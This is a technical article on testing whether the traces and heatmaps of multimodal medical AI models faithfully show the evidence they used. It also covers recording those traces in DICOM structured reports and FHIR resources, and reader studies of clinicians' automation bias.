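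There is less published evidence for ECGs. In *ECG-LLM* (2026), the model output a request for the ECG when given none, and incoherent text when given random noise. This is the right behaviour, but the paper gives no failure rate. *ECG-R1* (2026) randomly drops either the ECG signal or the ECG image during training so that the model can work with whichever remains. When a model can work with either input alone, the doctor has less sign that the other is missing, so the input list in the processing map becomes more important.

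A developer can take the test conditions from *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), which compares answers given the real image, a blank image, an image with shuffled pixels, no image, and a similar-looking image from another case. *CheXthought* (2026) adds blurred and low-resolution X-rays, and series of X-rays in reversed or random order. The constructed model should pass the test for a withheld recording only if it makes no statements about that recording in 300 cases. That would put the true rate of such statements below about 1% with 95% confidence.

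### Step 4: Plant a cue with a known location

A basic weakness of removal tests is that nobody knows beforehand what the model uses. A developer can get around this by giving a copy of the model a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

Real models learn shortcuts on their own. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and scored on average more than 10% above radiologists. It could only have used patterns in the questions and answer options. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* gives examples of such patterns, including phrasings that almost always go with the answer "yes" and demographic details that predict a particular diagnosis. Images can contain shortcuts too, such as the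 scanner settings mentioned earlier. A chest drain could be another, because doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung and a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

For the constructed X-ray, the test would work like this:

1. Add a small marker to one corner of the X-ray for 90% of the training patients with reduced pumping function and 10% of the others.
2. Train a copy of the model on these images.
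3. Add the marker to test X-rays that lack it, and confirm that the probability rises. If it doesn't, the copy hasn't learned the cue and the test can't continue.
4. Check whether the trace ranks the marker's square first. A reasonable pass mark is 95 of 100 patients.

On the ECG, the cue could be a pacing spike, the brief electrical pulse from a pacemaker. The constructed model receives one sample every 4 milliseconds, so a pulse of about 1 millisecond can fall between samples and be lost. The developer should first check that the spike is still present after processing. On the ultrasound, the cue could be a mark that appears in only three consecutive frames, which tests whether the trace can identify when something appears.

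The closest published test on waveforms uses features already in the signal instead of planted ones. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the height of one wave in each lead: the P-wave, the R-wave or the T-wave. A network that predicts the height of the T-wave has to use the T-wave, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it. The researchers tested four attribution methods in six experiments, one for each combination of two networks and three waves. Only plain saliency, which scores each sample by how fast the output changes with it, put the most weight near the correct wave in all six. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation were biased towards the tall R-wave even when the network was predicting the height of another wave.

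Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that this result may have an innocent explanation, since a network may need the R-wave to determine position within the heartbeat. They also write in the caption to their plots that all the methods, presumably including saliency, gave more weight to the QRS complex than to the wave in question. The experiment is a good reason to distrust Grad-CAM on ECGs but a weaker reason to trust saliency.

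A planted-cue test checks the attribution method on a copy of the model, so it can't confirm any citation from the model in use. A bright marker is also much easier to find than a wall that moves slightly too little. Passing this test should be necessary but not sufficient for accepting a method.

### Step 5: Edit the written reasoning

If the system writes an explanation, the developer can change one fact in it and see whether the answer follows. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two medical models that read images and text, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model first wrote its reasoning about a radiology image. Another language model then changed one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right", and worked out which answer the edited text implied. The researchers returned the edited reasoning to the original model in two ways:

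| How the edited reasoning returned | LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer | MedGemma adopted the implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| As outside evidence in the prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As the model's own words, which it had to continue | 73.5% | 61.6% |

The second method is the better test of whether the model uses its own reasoning. Rewording the text without changing any facts altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of the answers in that set-up, so the models were responding to the content. Both used their written reasoning most of the time, but the answer didn't follow the edit in more than a quarter of LLaVA-Med's cases and over a third of MedGemma's.

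The averages don't show how much the results varied by kind of statement. With the second method, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits about whether a finding was present, but only 17.2% of those that changed which side it was on. For MedGemma, the figures were 74.3% and 47.4%. The side results come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they matter because acting on the wrong side of the body is a well-known medical accident. A reviewer who reads "left" in a model's reasoning can't assume that the answer depends on it.

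These numbers may not generalise well. The models are small, and LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged about 11 words, so some edits came close to changing the stated answer itself. No doctors checked the edits or the implied answers.

Even a perfect score on the editing test would not show that the reasoning depends on the image. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a plain grey one, both models followed the edited text more often, so an answer can depend on reasoning that has no basis in the image. Asadi and colleagues found that explanations of non-existent images looked no different from explanations of real ones. The editing test is therefore useful only in combination with Step 3.

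Models seem to have trouble connecting their reasoning about ECGs to the signal. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) led models step by step through the diagnosis of 17 conditions, using more than 6,400 samples. The models could state the criteria for a diagnosis but rarely completed the whole chain of steps, mainly because they failed to tie the findings to the ECG. Written reasoning also doesn't necessarily improve the answer. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that medical models often answered questions about images less accurately when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly.

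In a draft report from the constructed model, the developer might change "the QRS complex lasts 140 ms" to "95 ms" and let the model continue. If the system calculates its output of 0.82 before it writes anything, the edit can't change that number, and the screen should label the text as commentary. If the text comes first, a reasonable pass mark, which neither LLaVA-Med nor MedGemma would meet, is that at least 90% of edits to each kind of statement move the output in the implied direction.

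### Why overlap with an expert's outline doesn't count

Many papers test a heatmap by measuring how much of it falls inside a region that an expert has drawn. This measures only plausibility, because a given heatmap would score the same whether or not the model used the region.

Han and Kim show how misleading heatmap overlap can be. Heatmaps for their two ultrasound models overlapped with the ventricle, as marked by an expert, 3.55 and 4.20 times as much as chance, a difference of 18%. But replacing the ventricle moved the first model's estimate only twice as much as replacing a control region, compared with six times for the second. In 62% of the first model's cases, replacing the ventricle or the region the heatmap highlighted made no noticeable difference to the estimate in either case, compared with 13% for the second. For the first model, overlap predicted which patients' estimates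 depended on the ventricle about as well as chance (AUC 0.52). Results in children, for the second model only, were similar to those in adults.

For ECGs, guidelines can replace the expert's outline. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 attribution methods highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that doctors use to diagnose four conditions. For reduced blood flow to the heart muscle, the relevant part is the ST segment, a low stretch between two tall waves. One method gave it 4.6% of the total weight and a modified version gave it 63.8%, compared with 38.1% for a random map. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition, and several mostly followed the height of the signal.

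Gumpfer and colleagues say they assess plausibility, but their results also matter for faithfulness, because heatmaps that differ this much for the same network can't all accurately show what it used. The comparison can't identify the accurate one, because the modified method agrees best with the guidelines and the network may not follow them.

### Which tests exist for which data

The studies discussed so far cover the three kinds of data unevenly:

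| Test | Still images | Waveforms | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Photographs and medical images | None | None |
| Removing evidence | Breast MRI | None | Heart ultrasound |
| Withholding or swapping | X-rays and other medical images | ECG, a few examples | General video questions; ultrasound embeddings in Bui and colleagues' study |
| Cue with a known location | None | ECG wave heights | None |
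| Editing the reasoning | Radiology images | None | None |

More methods exist for video outside medicine. *READ* (2026) tests heatmaps on general video clips by removing or inserting evidence in space, in time, and in both. A developer could apply the same procedure to ultrasound, as long as whatever replaces the removed evidence doesn't create false movement.

*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) instead measures how consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps are from one ultrasound frame to the next. Heatmaps from the network's middle layers were much less consistent than those for its final output. The results don't show whether this was a fault or a normal response to a moving heart. Heatmaps can also be consistently wrong, so measuring consistency can't replace a removal test.

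None of these studies ran the full set of tests on a model that combines video, waveforms and images. A developer of such a model would have to adapt the tests and report the results for each kind of data separately.

### For and against explaining a model afterwards

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model. Nnamdi and colleagues object to using them in medicine because they approximate what the model did and guarantee nothing. The tests above strengthen this objection, since the result of testing a heatmap can depend on the colour of the mask. Even a correct heatmap shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, a limit that Wagner and colleagues also note for ECGs. A measurement-first model avoids much of this trouble.

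Wagner and colleagues nevertheless defend post-hoc methods for auditing, because an auditor often has to examine a model that somebody else designed and can't insist on a more transparent one. Combining many heatmaps can also be useful. When the team combined the heatmaps for the 100 ECGs that a network scored highest for a given disease, the pattern largely matched the signs that cardiologists use. The same procedure could expose a network that relies on the wrong part of the signal. They don't claim that a single heatmap helps a doctor with an individual patient.

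That distinction seems right, because an audit can tolerate some wrong heatmaps if the errors don't all point the same way, but a doctor sees only one patient's trace and can't tell whether it is wrong. If a kind of citation passes the removal test for 95% of patients, doctors still get a misleading citation for one patient in 20.

The software can reduce this risk by running a short removal test for each patient before it displays anything. For the constructed case, one run without the cited evidence and 20 runs with random controls would be enough to catch a citation as poor as the one for frames 10 to 28. Asadi and colleagues describe a related check that compares a heart model's answers with those it gives when the images are missing. In their own companion study, they report that this check eliminated descriptions of non-existent images without reducing diagnostic accuracy. If a citation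 fails the removal test, the screen should still show the doctor the full recording but shouldn't indicate which part of it mattered.

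## Storing the trace in the medical record

The simplest way to store a trace is as a picture. In the constructed case, the software could draw the outline of the left ventricle on frame 28, print the cited part of the ECG underneath, add the 0.82 and send the result to the hospital's image archive. The DICOM term for such a picture, basically a screenshot, is "secondary capture". Some products send a PDF instead.

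A doctor can look at a screenshot of a video frame or an ECG wave but can't do much else with it. She can't click on it to play the loop from frame 28, and ECG software can't reliably remeasure a printed wave. Screenshots are also hard to search. If the hospital learns that lead I of one ECG machine was faulty for a month, it needs to find every output that cited that lead during the month, and someone would have to look at each screenshot to do so.

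### The content tree

DICOM's alternative is the structured report, a file of coded entries arranged in a tree. Each entry, or content item, has a type, usually a name, and a value. JIRA's *SR(RDSR)のバリエーションに触れる Update 2025* (2025), a seminar by the Japanese medical-imaging industry association, uses a heart rate as an example. The item's type is "number", and its name is code 8867-4 from LOINC, a public list of codes for medical measurements. Its value is 68 and its unit is beats per minute. Software from another manufacturer can recognise the code whatever language the report is in.

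The links between items also have types, and two of them matter most for a trace:

- INFERRED FROM links a measurement or judgement to the evidence that supports it.
- SELECTED FROM links a set of coordinates to the image or waveform they belong to.

The coordinates come in two main kinds. Spatial coordinates (SCOORD) mark a point or shape on an image, and temporal coordinates (TCOORD) mark a moment or period in a recording. A simplified tree for the constructed case looks like this:

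- AI result
  - Reduced pumping function, probability 0.82
    1. INFERRED FROM an SCOORD: the outline of the left ventricle, SELECTED FROM frame 28 of the ultrasound loop
    2. INFERRED FROM an SCOORD: a box from 1,030 to 1,630 pixels across and 1,080 to 1,780 down, SELECTED FROM the chest X-ray
    3. INFERRED FROM a TCOORD: samples 2,051 to 2,251, SELECTED FROM lead I of the ECG
    4. Algorithm name
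    5. Algorithm version
    6. Attribution scores: ultrasound 0.37, ECG 0.18, X-ray 0.06

At 500 samples a second, with the first sample numbered 1, the ECG segment runs from 4.10 to 4.50 seconds and covers the QRS complex and most of the T-wave. Frame 28 falls at 4.54 seconds on the same time axis, just after the segment ends. The two items are separate pieces of evidence, so this gap is not an error.

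The tree especially suits a measurement-first model. The general measurement template in DICOM's *Structured Reporting Templates* (2026) lets software infer one number from others and name the equation it used. The ejection fraction of 40% could link to the volumes of 150 and 90 millilitres, and each volume could link to its outline on frame 10 or frame 28. A cardiologist who doubts the 40% can follow the links to the outline that needs correcting.

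The software can create an INFERRED FROM link even if the evidence did not affect the output. A citation that failed the removal test would then look the same in the file as one that passed. The developer should add an item with the test result and leave out the link if the citation failed.

### Pointing to a period of time

DICOM's *Temporal Coordinates Macro* (2024) defines six range types for a TCOORD:

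| Range type | What it marks | Possible use on an ECG |
|---|---|---|
| POINT | One moment | The peak of an R-wave |
| MULTIPOINT | Several moments | Every R-wave in an irregular rhythm |
| SEGMENT | The period between two moments | One QRS complex |
| MULTISEGMENT | Several periods | The same wave in several beats |
| BEGIN | From one moment to beyond the end of the recording | A rhythm that starts and doesn't stop |
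| END | From before the start of the recording up to one moment | A rhythm that was already present and then stops |

The constructed trace uses a SEGMENT, whose two ends the software can specify in any of three ways. The clock times below assume that the ECG began at 10:15:00.

| Way of giving time | ECG segment in the constructed case | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample positions | 2,051 and 2,251 | Only for waveforms, and only for channels in one multiplex group (a set of channels stored together at the same sampling rate) |
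| Seconds after the start of the data | 4.10 and 4.50 | Recordings that start at different times have different zero points |
| Absolute date and time | 10:15:04.10 and 10:15:04.50 | Only as accurate as the device's clock |

Sample positions are the safest choice for a single ECG because they identify the exact values in the file even if the clock was wrong. Counting from 0 instead of 1 by mistake would shift the segment by only 2 milliseconds.

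One TCOORD can also select from images and a waveform together. To mark the contraction in both recordings, the developer could use a single SEGMENT from 10:15:04.18 to 10:15:04.54, which would cover frames 10 to 28 of the loop and samples 2,091 to 2,271 of the ECG. Of the three ways to specify the segment, only absolute time works here. Sample positions don't apply to video, and 4.18 seconds after the start is within the ECG but past the end of the 2-second loop. Because the segment relies on absolute time, it is right for both recordings only if their clocks agree.

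In DICOM's template for temporal coordinates, a TCOORD can select only from a waveform. The template is extensible, so a developer may add the link to the ultrasound loop, but a viewer designed around the template could ignore it. It is safer to store separate pointers to the ultrasound and the ECG as well.

A TCOORD can refer to an SCOORD to mark a region in both space and time. But the front wall moves during the contraction, so the software needs a separate outline to cite it in each of the seven frames the model received between frames 10 and 28.

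### What lacks a standard code

The coordinates are easy to store because the standard defines how to write them. The other parts of the trace vary:

| Part of the trace | Support in the standard |
|---|---|
| Algorithm name and version | A standard template, which a measurement can include |
| Probability of 0.82 | A code called "Certainty of Finding", but no agreed meaning |
| Attribution scores and their baseline | No row in the general measurement template |
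| Result of the removal test | No row in the general measurement template |

The probability has no agreed meaning. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) writes profiles, which are detailed rules for using standards such as DICOM. Its *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) notes that physicians often want confidence, certainty and probability for sorting results, but that nobody has clearly defined these terms. For now, each developer decides what its number means. Another product's 0.82 might be an uncalibrated score, and software that compared the two values would treat them as equal.

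A developer should look for a suitable term for the attribution scores in DICOM's code list and define a private code if there isn't one. Other manufacturers' software can display a privately coded item but can't interpret it. One product might store the ECG's contribution as 0.18 on the probability scale and another as 0.8 in log-odds, so the report should state the method, scale and baseline in words next to each score.

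Heatmaps are better stored as DICOM parametric maps than as screenshots, whose colours are fixed. Each pixel in a parametric map holds a measured or calculated value, so a viewer can lay the map over the original X-ray and change the colours or the threshold.

The report should also include the status of each input. IHE assigns details of failed runs to separate workflow records instead of the results, which is sensible when a failed run produces no result. But when the model returns a probability despite a missing X-ray, a warning in another system would be easy to overlook, so the software should store the warning with the probability.

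### Links from the health record

Structured reports usually stay in the image archive, while the treating doctor works mostly in the electronic health record. Many record systems exchange data through FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7. FHIR divides a record into units called resources. One type of resource, the Observation, can hold a measurement or finding such as the 0.82.

HL7's *Resource ImagingSelection* describes the resource that links an Observation to part of a DICOM recording. One ImagingSelection can refer to only one series, which is a group of related files within an examination. The loop, the ECG and the X-ray come from different devices, so each needs its own:

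| Evidence | What ImagingSelection can give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricle in the ultrasound | Frame 28 and the outline | Nothing |
| Region of the chest X-ray | The box, as a closed line | Nothing |
| ECG segment | Lead I, as multiplex group 1, channel 1 | The period from 4.10 to 4.50 seconds |

As of September 2026, the working version of FHIR had no element for a time interval within a waveform. So the ECG link by itself would open all 10 seconds of lead I, and the doctor would have to find the right beat.

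The structured report can fill this gap because an ImagingSelection can also point to a single item in a report's content tree, identifying it by its position at each level. In the simplified tree, the TCOORD is at position 1, 1, 3 (the root, the first item below it, and the third item below that). The software follows this reference to the TCOORD, reads the sample range 2,051 to 2,251, and opens the ECG there. This requires the software to retrieve the report and interpret temporal coordinates, which is more than a simple link to an image requires.

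HL7 is drafting a guide for converting structured reports into FHIR resources. The guide includes a version of ImagingSelection, described in HL7's *Imaging Selection*, that links the converted data to the original item in the report. A reviewer could then check whether the conversion lost anything.

ImagingSelection can also identify the network service that supplies the recording, so that the record system can request frame 28 directly. Its "inactive" status is for cases where software selected an image and a user judged the selection irrelevant. A doctor's rejection of a cited region could therefore stay in the record.

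A hospital's version of FHIR determines which of these features it can use. Release 4 has no ImagingSelection resource. Release 5, which HL7 lists as the current published version, includes it but uses one general-purpose element for both frame numbers and waveform channels. The separate elements described here are in Release 6, which HL7 has put to ballot but not yet published.

### Labelling the output as AI

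Someone who finds the 0.82 in the health record also needs to know that it came from a model. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to recording this. HL7's *General Guidance* explains the guide's two levels.

At the first level, the software attaches the label AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", to the Observation. The label goes into a field that every FHIR resource has, so a record system can find it without interpreting the rest of the content. It can also apply to a single element, such as one AI-generated diagnosis code in a report that a doctor otherwise wrote. The label covers any involvement of AI but doesn't show whether a person reviewed the result.

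The second level uses a resource called Provenance, which connects the output to:

- the model, through a Device resource that gives its name, version and manufacturer;
- a model card, which is the developer's summary of such things as how it trained the model and what the model is for;
- the inputs, including the patient's data and any prompt (the instructions given to a generative model);
- the people involved, such as a clinician who verified the output.

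HL7 strongly recommends using both levels, because otherwise a record system has to look for a Provenance resource behind every piece of data.

In the constructed case, the Provenance resource would list the whole loop, ECG and X-ray as inputs, while the Observation would link to the frame, segment and region that the trace cites. Keeping the two lists separate lets a second reader see what was available to the model but not cited in the trace. The guide lists details to record about the model, its inputs and the process around it, but it doesn't include attribution, so a record could follow the guide fully without showing which recording mattered most.

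HL7 suggests that later users may be able to rely on a result with less scrutiny if a person has verified it. But the software would record a cardiologist as a verifier whether they replayed the loop or clicked "approve" after two seconds. A hospital should therefore define what a person has to open before the software records them as a verifier.

HL7 also warns that a full account of the process is very verbose and may not be justified after a model's initial period of use. But incidents can happen at any time, so a full account that is too bulky for the health record should go into the system logs.

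HL7 put the guide to ballot as a standard for trial use but had not published an official version by May 2026, and the working copy still carried the ballot label in July. The ballot version is based on FHIR Release 4, which has no ImagingSelection resource. A hospital on Release 4 could follow the guide to label the 0.82 and identify the model, but would need another way to link to frame 28, such as a reference to the structured report.

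### What products support

The AIR profile sets out how AI software should store its results and how viewers should display them. IHE published the current text in July 2022 for trial implementation, the stage in which manufacturers test a profile before it becomes final. The profile excludes secondary captures because a database or decision-support system can't use them. It requires support for parametric maps, mainly because heatmaps are common in AI results, although IHE acknowledges research questioning the usefulness of heatmaps.

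The profile would cover the ultrasound outline and the X-ray box in the constructed trace, but not the ECG segment. IHE limits the profile to image analysis and excludes other kinds of data, the provenance of the model and conversion to FHIR. IHE Europe lists qualitative findings, measurements, locations, regions, parametric maps, tracking identifiers and references to images as the basic kinds of result that a product can store, but not periods in a waveform. Products may go beyond the profile, but manufacturers then have to agree on the details with each other.

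Viewers are the least reliable part of the process for the ECG. A structured report contains no display instructions, and JIRA notes that the system opening the report determines how it is displayed. IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data* describes how a human monitor checks whether a product displays sample AI results properly during a testing event called a Connectathon. But AIR's display requirements follow the same list of results, which has no category for temporal coordinates. A viewer can therefore meet them without being able to open an ECG at 4.10 seconds, and it is unclear how many viewers can do so.

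The DICOM standard's support for waveforms is improving. *Supplement 239* (2024) introduced a structured report specifically for waveform annotations, whether made by a person or software. The open-source toolkit DCMTK has since added support for it (Riesmeier, *Add support for Supplement 239*), which helps developers read and write these reports, but doctors still need a viewer that displays them. The new report type can't hold the whole constructed trace, because it allows TCOORDs and references to waveforms but no images or SCOORDs (DICOM, *Waveform Annotation SR IOD Module Table*, 2026). A trace that combines an ECG with ultrasound and X-ray needs a more general type, such as the Comprehensive 3D report that AIR uses.

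Barnett writes in *Channeling AI* that some AI products still deliver their results only as images (secondary captures) or PDFs, so radiologists have to dictate the measurements into their own reports. He attributes part of the difficulty to the flexibility of structured reports, which lets two products encode the same result differently. Barnett heads a company that works on structured-report integration, so he has an interest in the problem, and he doesn't estimate how common it is.

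A product can output both a picture and a structured report. Siemens Healthineers' *DICOM Conformance Statement AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray VB10A* (2023) lists both among the software's outputs, together with presentation states, which store display settings and annotations for the original image. The constructed model should also output both, so that a reviewer whose viewer can't read the report can still see the picture. The picture should include the report's identifier, so that a reviewer who starts from the picture can still find the original recordings.

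Before buying such a product, a hospital should ask the manufacturer to load a sample report into the hospital's own viewer and open each piece of evidence from the report. If the viewer shows "samples 2,051 to 2,251" as text instead of opening the ECG, the doctor still has to search for the beat, even though the trace is stored correctly.

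## Testing whether clinicians catch errors with the trace

A doctor may accept a wrong output even when the trace passes every removal test and opens the right heartbeat in the viewer. Measuring how often this happens requires a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose the same stored cases under different conditions and researchers compare their answers with the known correct diagnosis.

### An experiment with heart ultrasound

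*Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025* (2026) reports the published experiment closest to the constructed case. Researchers in London trained a network to tell from ultrasound clips whether a patient had had a heart attack. Eight trainee cardiologists then judged clips in three forms: plain, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus a Grad-CAM heatmap. The trainees were 77% accurate on plain clips, and the prediction didn't improve their accuracy. With the heatmap, accuracy fell to 72%, and specificity, the share of healthy hearts recognised as healthy, fell from 93.8% to 83.8%.

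The study was small, with 25 test clips, and the reported figures imply that 10 of these showed healthy hearts. If every trainee judged all ten in each form, the drop in specificity comes to eight extra false alarms in 80 readings. The p-value of 0.046 is just below the usual limit of 0.05. The model's accuracy of 80% is consistent with false alarms on three of the ten healthy hearts, so the trainees may have followed the model's mistakes more readily when a heatmap came with them. Separate results for the clips that the model got wrong would settle this, but the abstract doesn't give them.

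### Biased AI with explanations

The best-known earlier study is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 US states each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

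Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a fall of 9.1 points when the biased model came with explanations. The explanations therefore reduced the loss by about two points at most, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that they did not offset the harm from the biased model. Studies are easier to run with written cases than with real ones, but clinicians who can't examine the patient may rely more on the AI.

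### Later studies of images and video

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians read chest X-rays with AI diagnoses explained in several formats. Across all formats, about half of the physicians trusted the AI's false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses by physicians. A box on the image with a written report did best, but 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, so the ranking of formats is tentative.

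An explanation can also lead readers to reject a correct output. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant tumour that the model identified correctly. Seven of the eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of "benign". The researchers picked out this single case as controversial, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a study has to count rejected correct outputs as well as accepted wrong ones.

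Some studies do report a benefit. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap together with the model's certainty raised radiologists' accuracy on suspicious breast findings by 2.8%. The heatmap alone didn't help, and the radiologists rated it the least useful aid. They found it unintuitive because it mostly marked the edge of the tumour, while they looked at the lesion itself.

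Other gains come from the AI's output itself, whether or not it is explained. In *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists*, sensitivity for stomach tumours and their precursors was 81.7% with AI and 63.8% without, at about the same specificity. For heart ultrasound, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found a smaller and statistically uncertain gain, with an AUC of 0.883 with AI and 0.865 without (p = 0.064). Two of the five cardiologists improved significantly. None accepted the AI's advice consistently, but those who accepted more of it generally improved more. When the AI is usually right, a display could therefore raise average accuracy just by making readers more compliant.

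A study of 35 neurosurgeons, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), most clearly separates the benefit of an AI from the benefit of its explanation. The surgeons' accuracy on brain MRI scans was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing it got worse.

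### A study of waveforms

For ECGs, most of the evidence concerns what clinicians think of explanations. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find heatmaps "somewhat helpful", mainly as reassurance, and rarely change a patient's treatment because of them. The 23 British clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* valued explanations but considered them unnecessary if the system was accurate. The reassurance may be undeserved. *From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) discusses an evaluation that tested 12 attribution methods on ECG networks, using more than 1.5 million heatmaps, and found that the methods had limited reliability.

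The most informative waveform experiment is a sleep medicine study by Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight professional scorers marked arousals (brief interruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. The scorers saw the AI's suggestions either alone or with explanations, which included confidence scores and marks on the parts of each signal that mattered. The suggestions appeared either from the start or only after the scorer had scored the recording unaided.

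The main result is that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI to check their own finished work. That number is problematic because it divides each team's F1 score by the AI's own score on the same recording, and each condition used a different patient. The teams' actual scores were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a gain of 13%. The rest of the 30% arises because the AI scored lower on the recording used with explanations (0.66, against 0.75).

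The second problem is that the 30% measures agreement with the hospital's original annotations, and the AI had learned from annotations of the same kind. Kraft and colleagues also built a more neutral answer key from the unaided readings of all eight scorers and the original annotator. Against that key, the scorers' average F1 score was 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions. With the suggestions, they found more of the real arousals (84% instead of 69%) but also marked more false ones. They added many events that the AI suggested and seldom deleted any of their own. On average, they couldn't reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

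### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. One of the sleep scorers risked the second error by checking only the parts of the night that the AI had highlighted.

Wrong AI suggestions can affect even specialists' diagnoses. In the mammography study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists who consulted the suggestions made the correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time when it was wrong.

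An overlay gives readers something to check, but it may be the wrong thing. A cardiologist who sees the left ventricle highlighted can confirm that the model responded to the relevant part of the heart, but a model that overestimates the risk will usually respond to the left ventricle too. Suppose the overlay looks convincing for 90% of correct outputs and 85% of wrong ones, and the model is right for 80% of patients. A convincing overlay then raises the chance that the output is right from 80% to only 81%, so a doctor who takes it as confirmation will be far more confident than the overlay justifies.

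The studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed fit this account. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it misclassified. In another, explanations made six readers more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. An eye-tracking study found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. In the largest experiment mentioned, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without added numbers.

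Most research would miss the problem because it doesn't explicitly test safety. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it, but more trust is an improvement only when the outputs are trustworthy. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two of the six found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

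### Designing the reader study

A developer of the constructed model should compare two displays: the output alone, and the output with the trace. Comparing the trace with no AI at all would credit the trace with whatever the prediction does by itself. The study needs the following:

- **The same readers in both conditions.** *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms* is a useful model. Four readers judged 200 X-ray video studies with and without an AI overlay, in random order and at least a week apart, so that they were less likely to remember the cases.
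- **Enough cases in which the AI is wrong.** The angiogram study made sure that 40 of its 200 patients had abnormal heart function. That is a different quota, because a model that is right 95% of the time would be wrong in only about ten of the 200.
- **The model's own mistakes.** Researchers should take them from stored examinations and show the trace that the system really produced. An invented mistake may come with an unusually bad trace, which would make it too easy to catch.
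- **Correct outputs with odd-looking traces**, to see how often readers reject them.
- **An independent answer key**, such as an ejection fraction from cardiac MRI. *HUMAN-MACHINE INTERACTION IN OPTICAL POLYP DIAGNOSIS* uses laboratory examination of the removed polyp, and looks separately at the AI outputs that endoscopists accepted and those they rejected.

A study that tests only correct AI advice is almost useless for judging safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations but, as it acknowledges, tested only correct advice, so a reader who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score. Viewing conditions matter too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used their own devices and couldn't go back to an earlier image during an examination, and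 their accuracy was lower than expected. In the constructed case, readers must be able to replay the loop, since that is how they would catch an error.

Suppose that the constructed study has 200 cases, and that the AI is wrong in 40. A typical reader's results are:

| Cases | Output alone | Output with trace |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (160) | 128 correct (80%) | 144 correct (90%) |
| AI wrong (40) | 24 errors caught (60%) | 22 errors caught (55%) |
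| All (200) | 152 correct (76%) | 166 correct (83%) |

The reader caught two fewer errors with the trace. The whole gain in the bottom row comes from cases in which the AI was right and the trace persuaded the reader to agree, so a report that gave only that row would make the trace look like a clear success.

Overall accuracy can hide this drop in errors caught for almost any realistic model. With these percentages, the trace raises overall accuracy unless the AI is wrong in more than two thirds of cases, and the gain grows as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong in only 10% of cases, the trace would raise accuracy from 78% to 86.5%, even though clinicians would catch 55% of the AI's errors instead of 60%.

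A hospital could reasonably want this trace, because 14 more patients in 200 get the right diagnosis with it. Whether it's worth using depends on how much harm the mistakes do, since an uncaught error may leave a patient untreated or give them drugs they don't need. But the hospital can't count the trace as a safeguard against the model's errors, or use it to justify weaker checks elsewhere.

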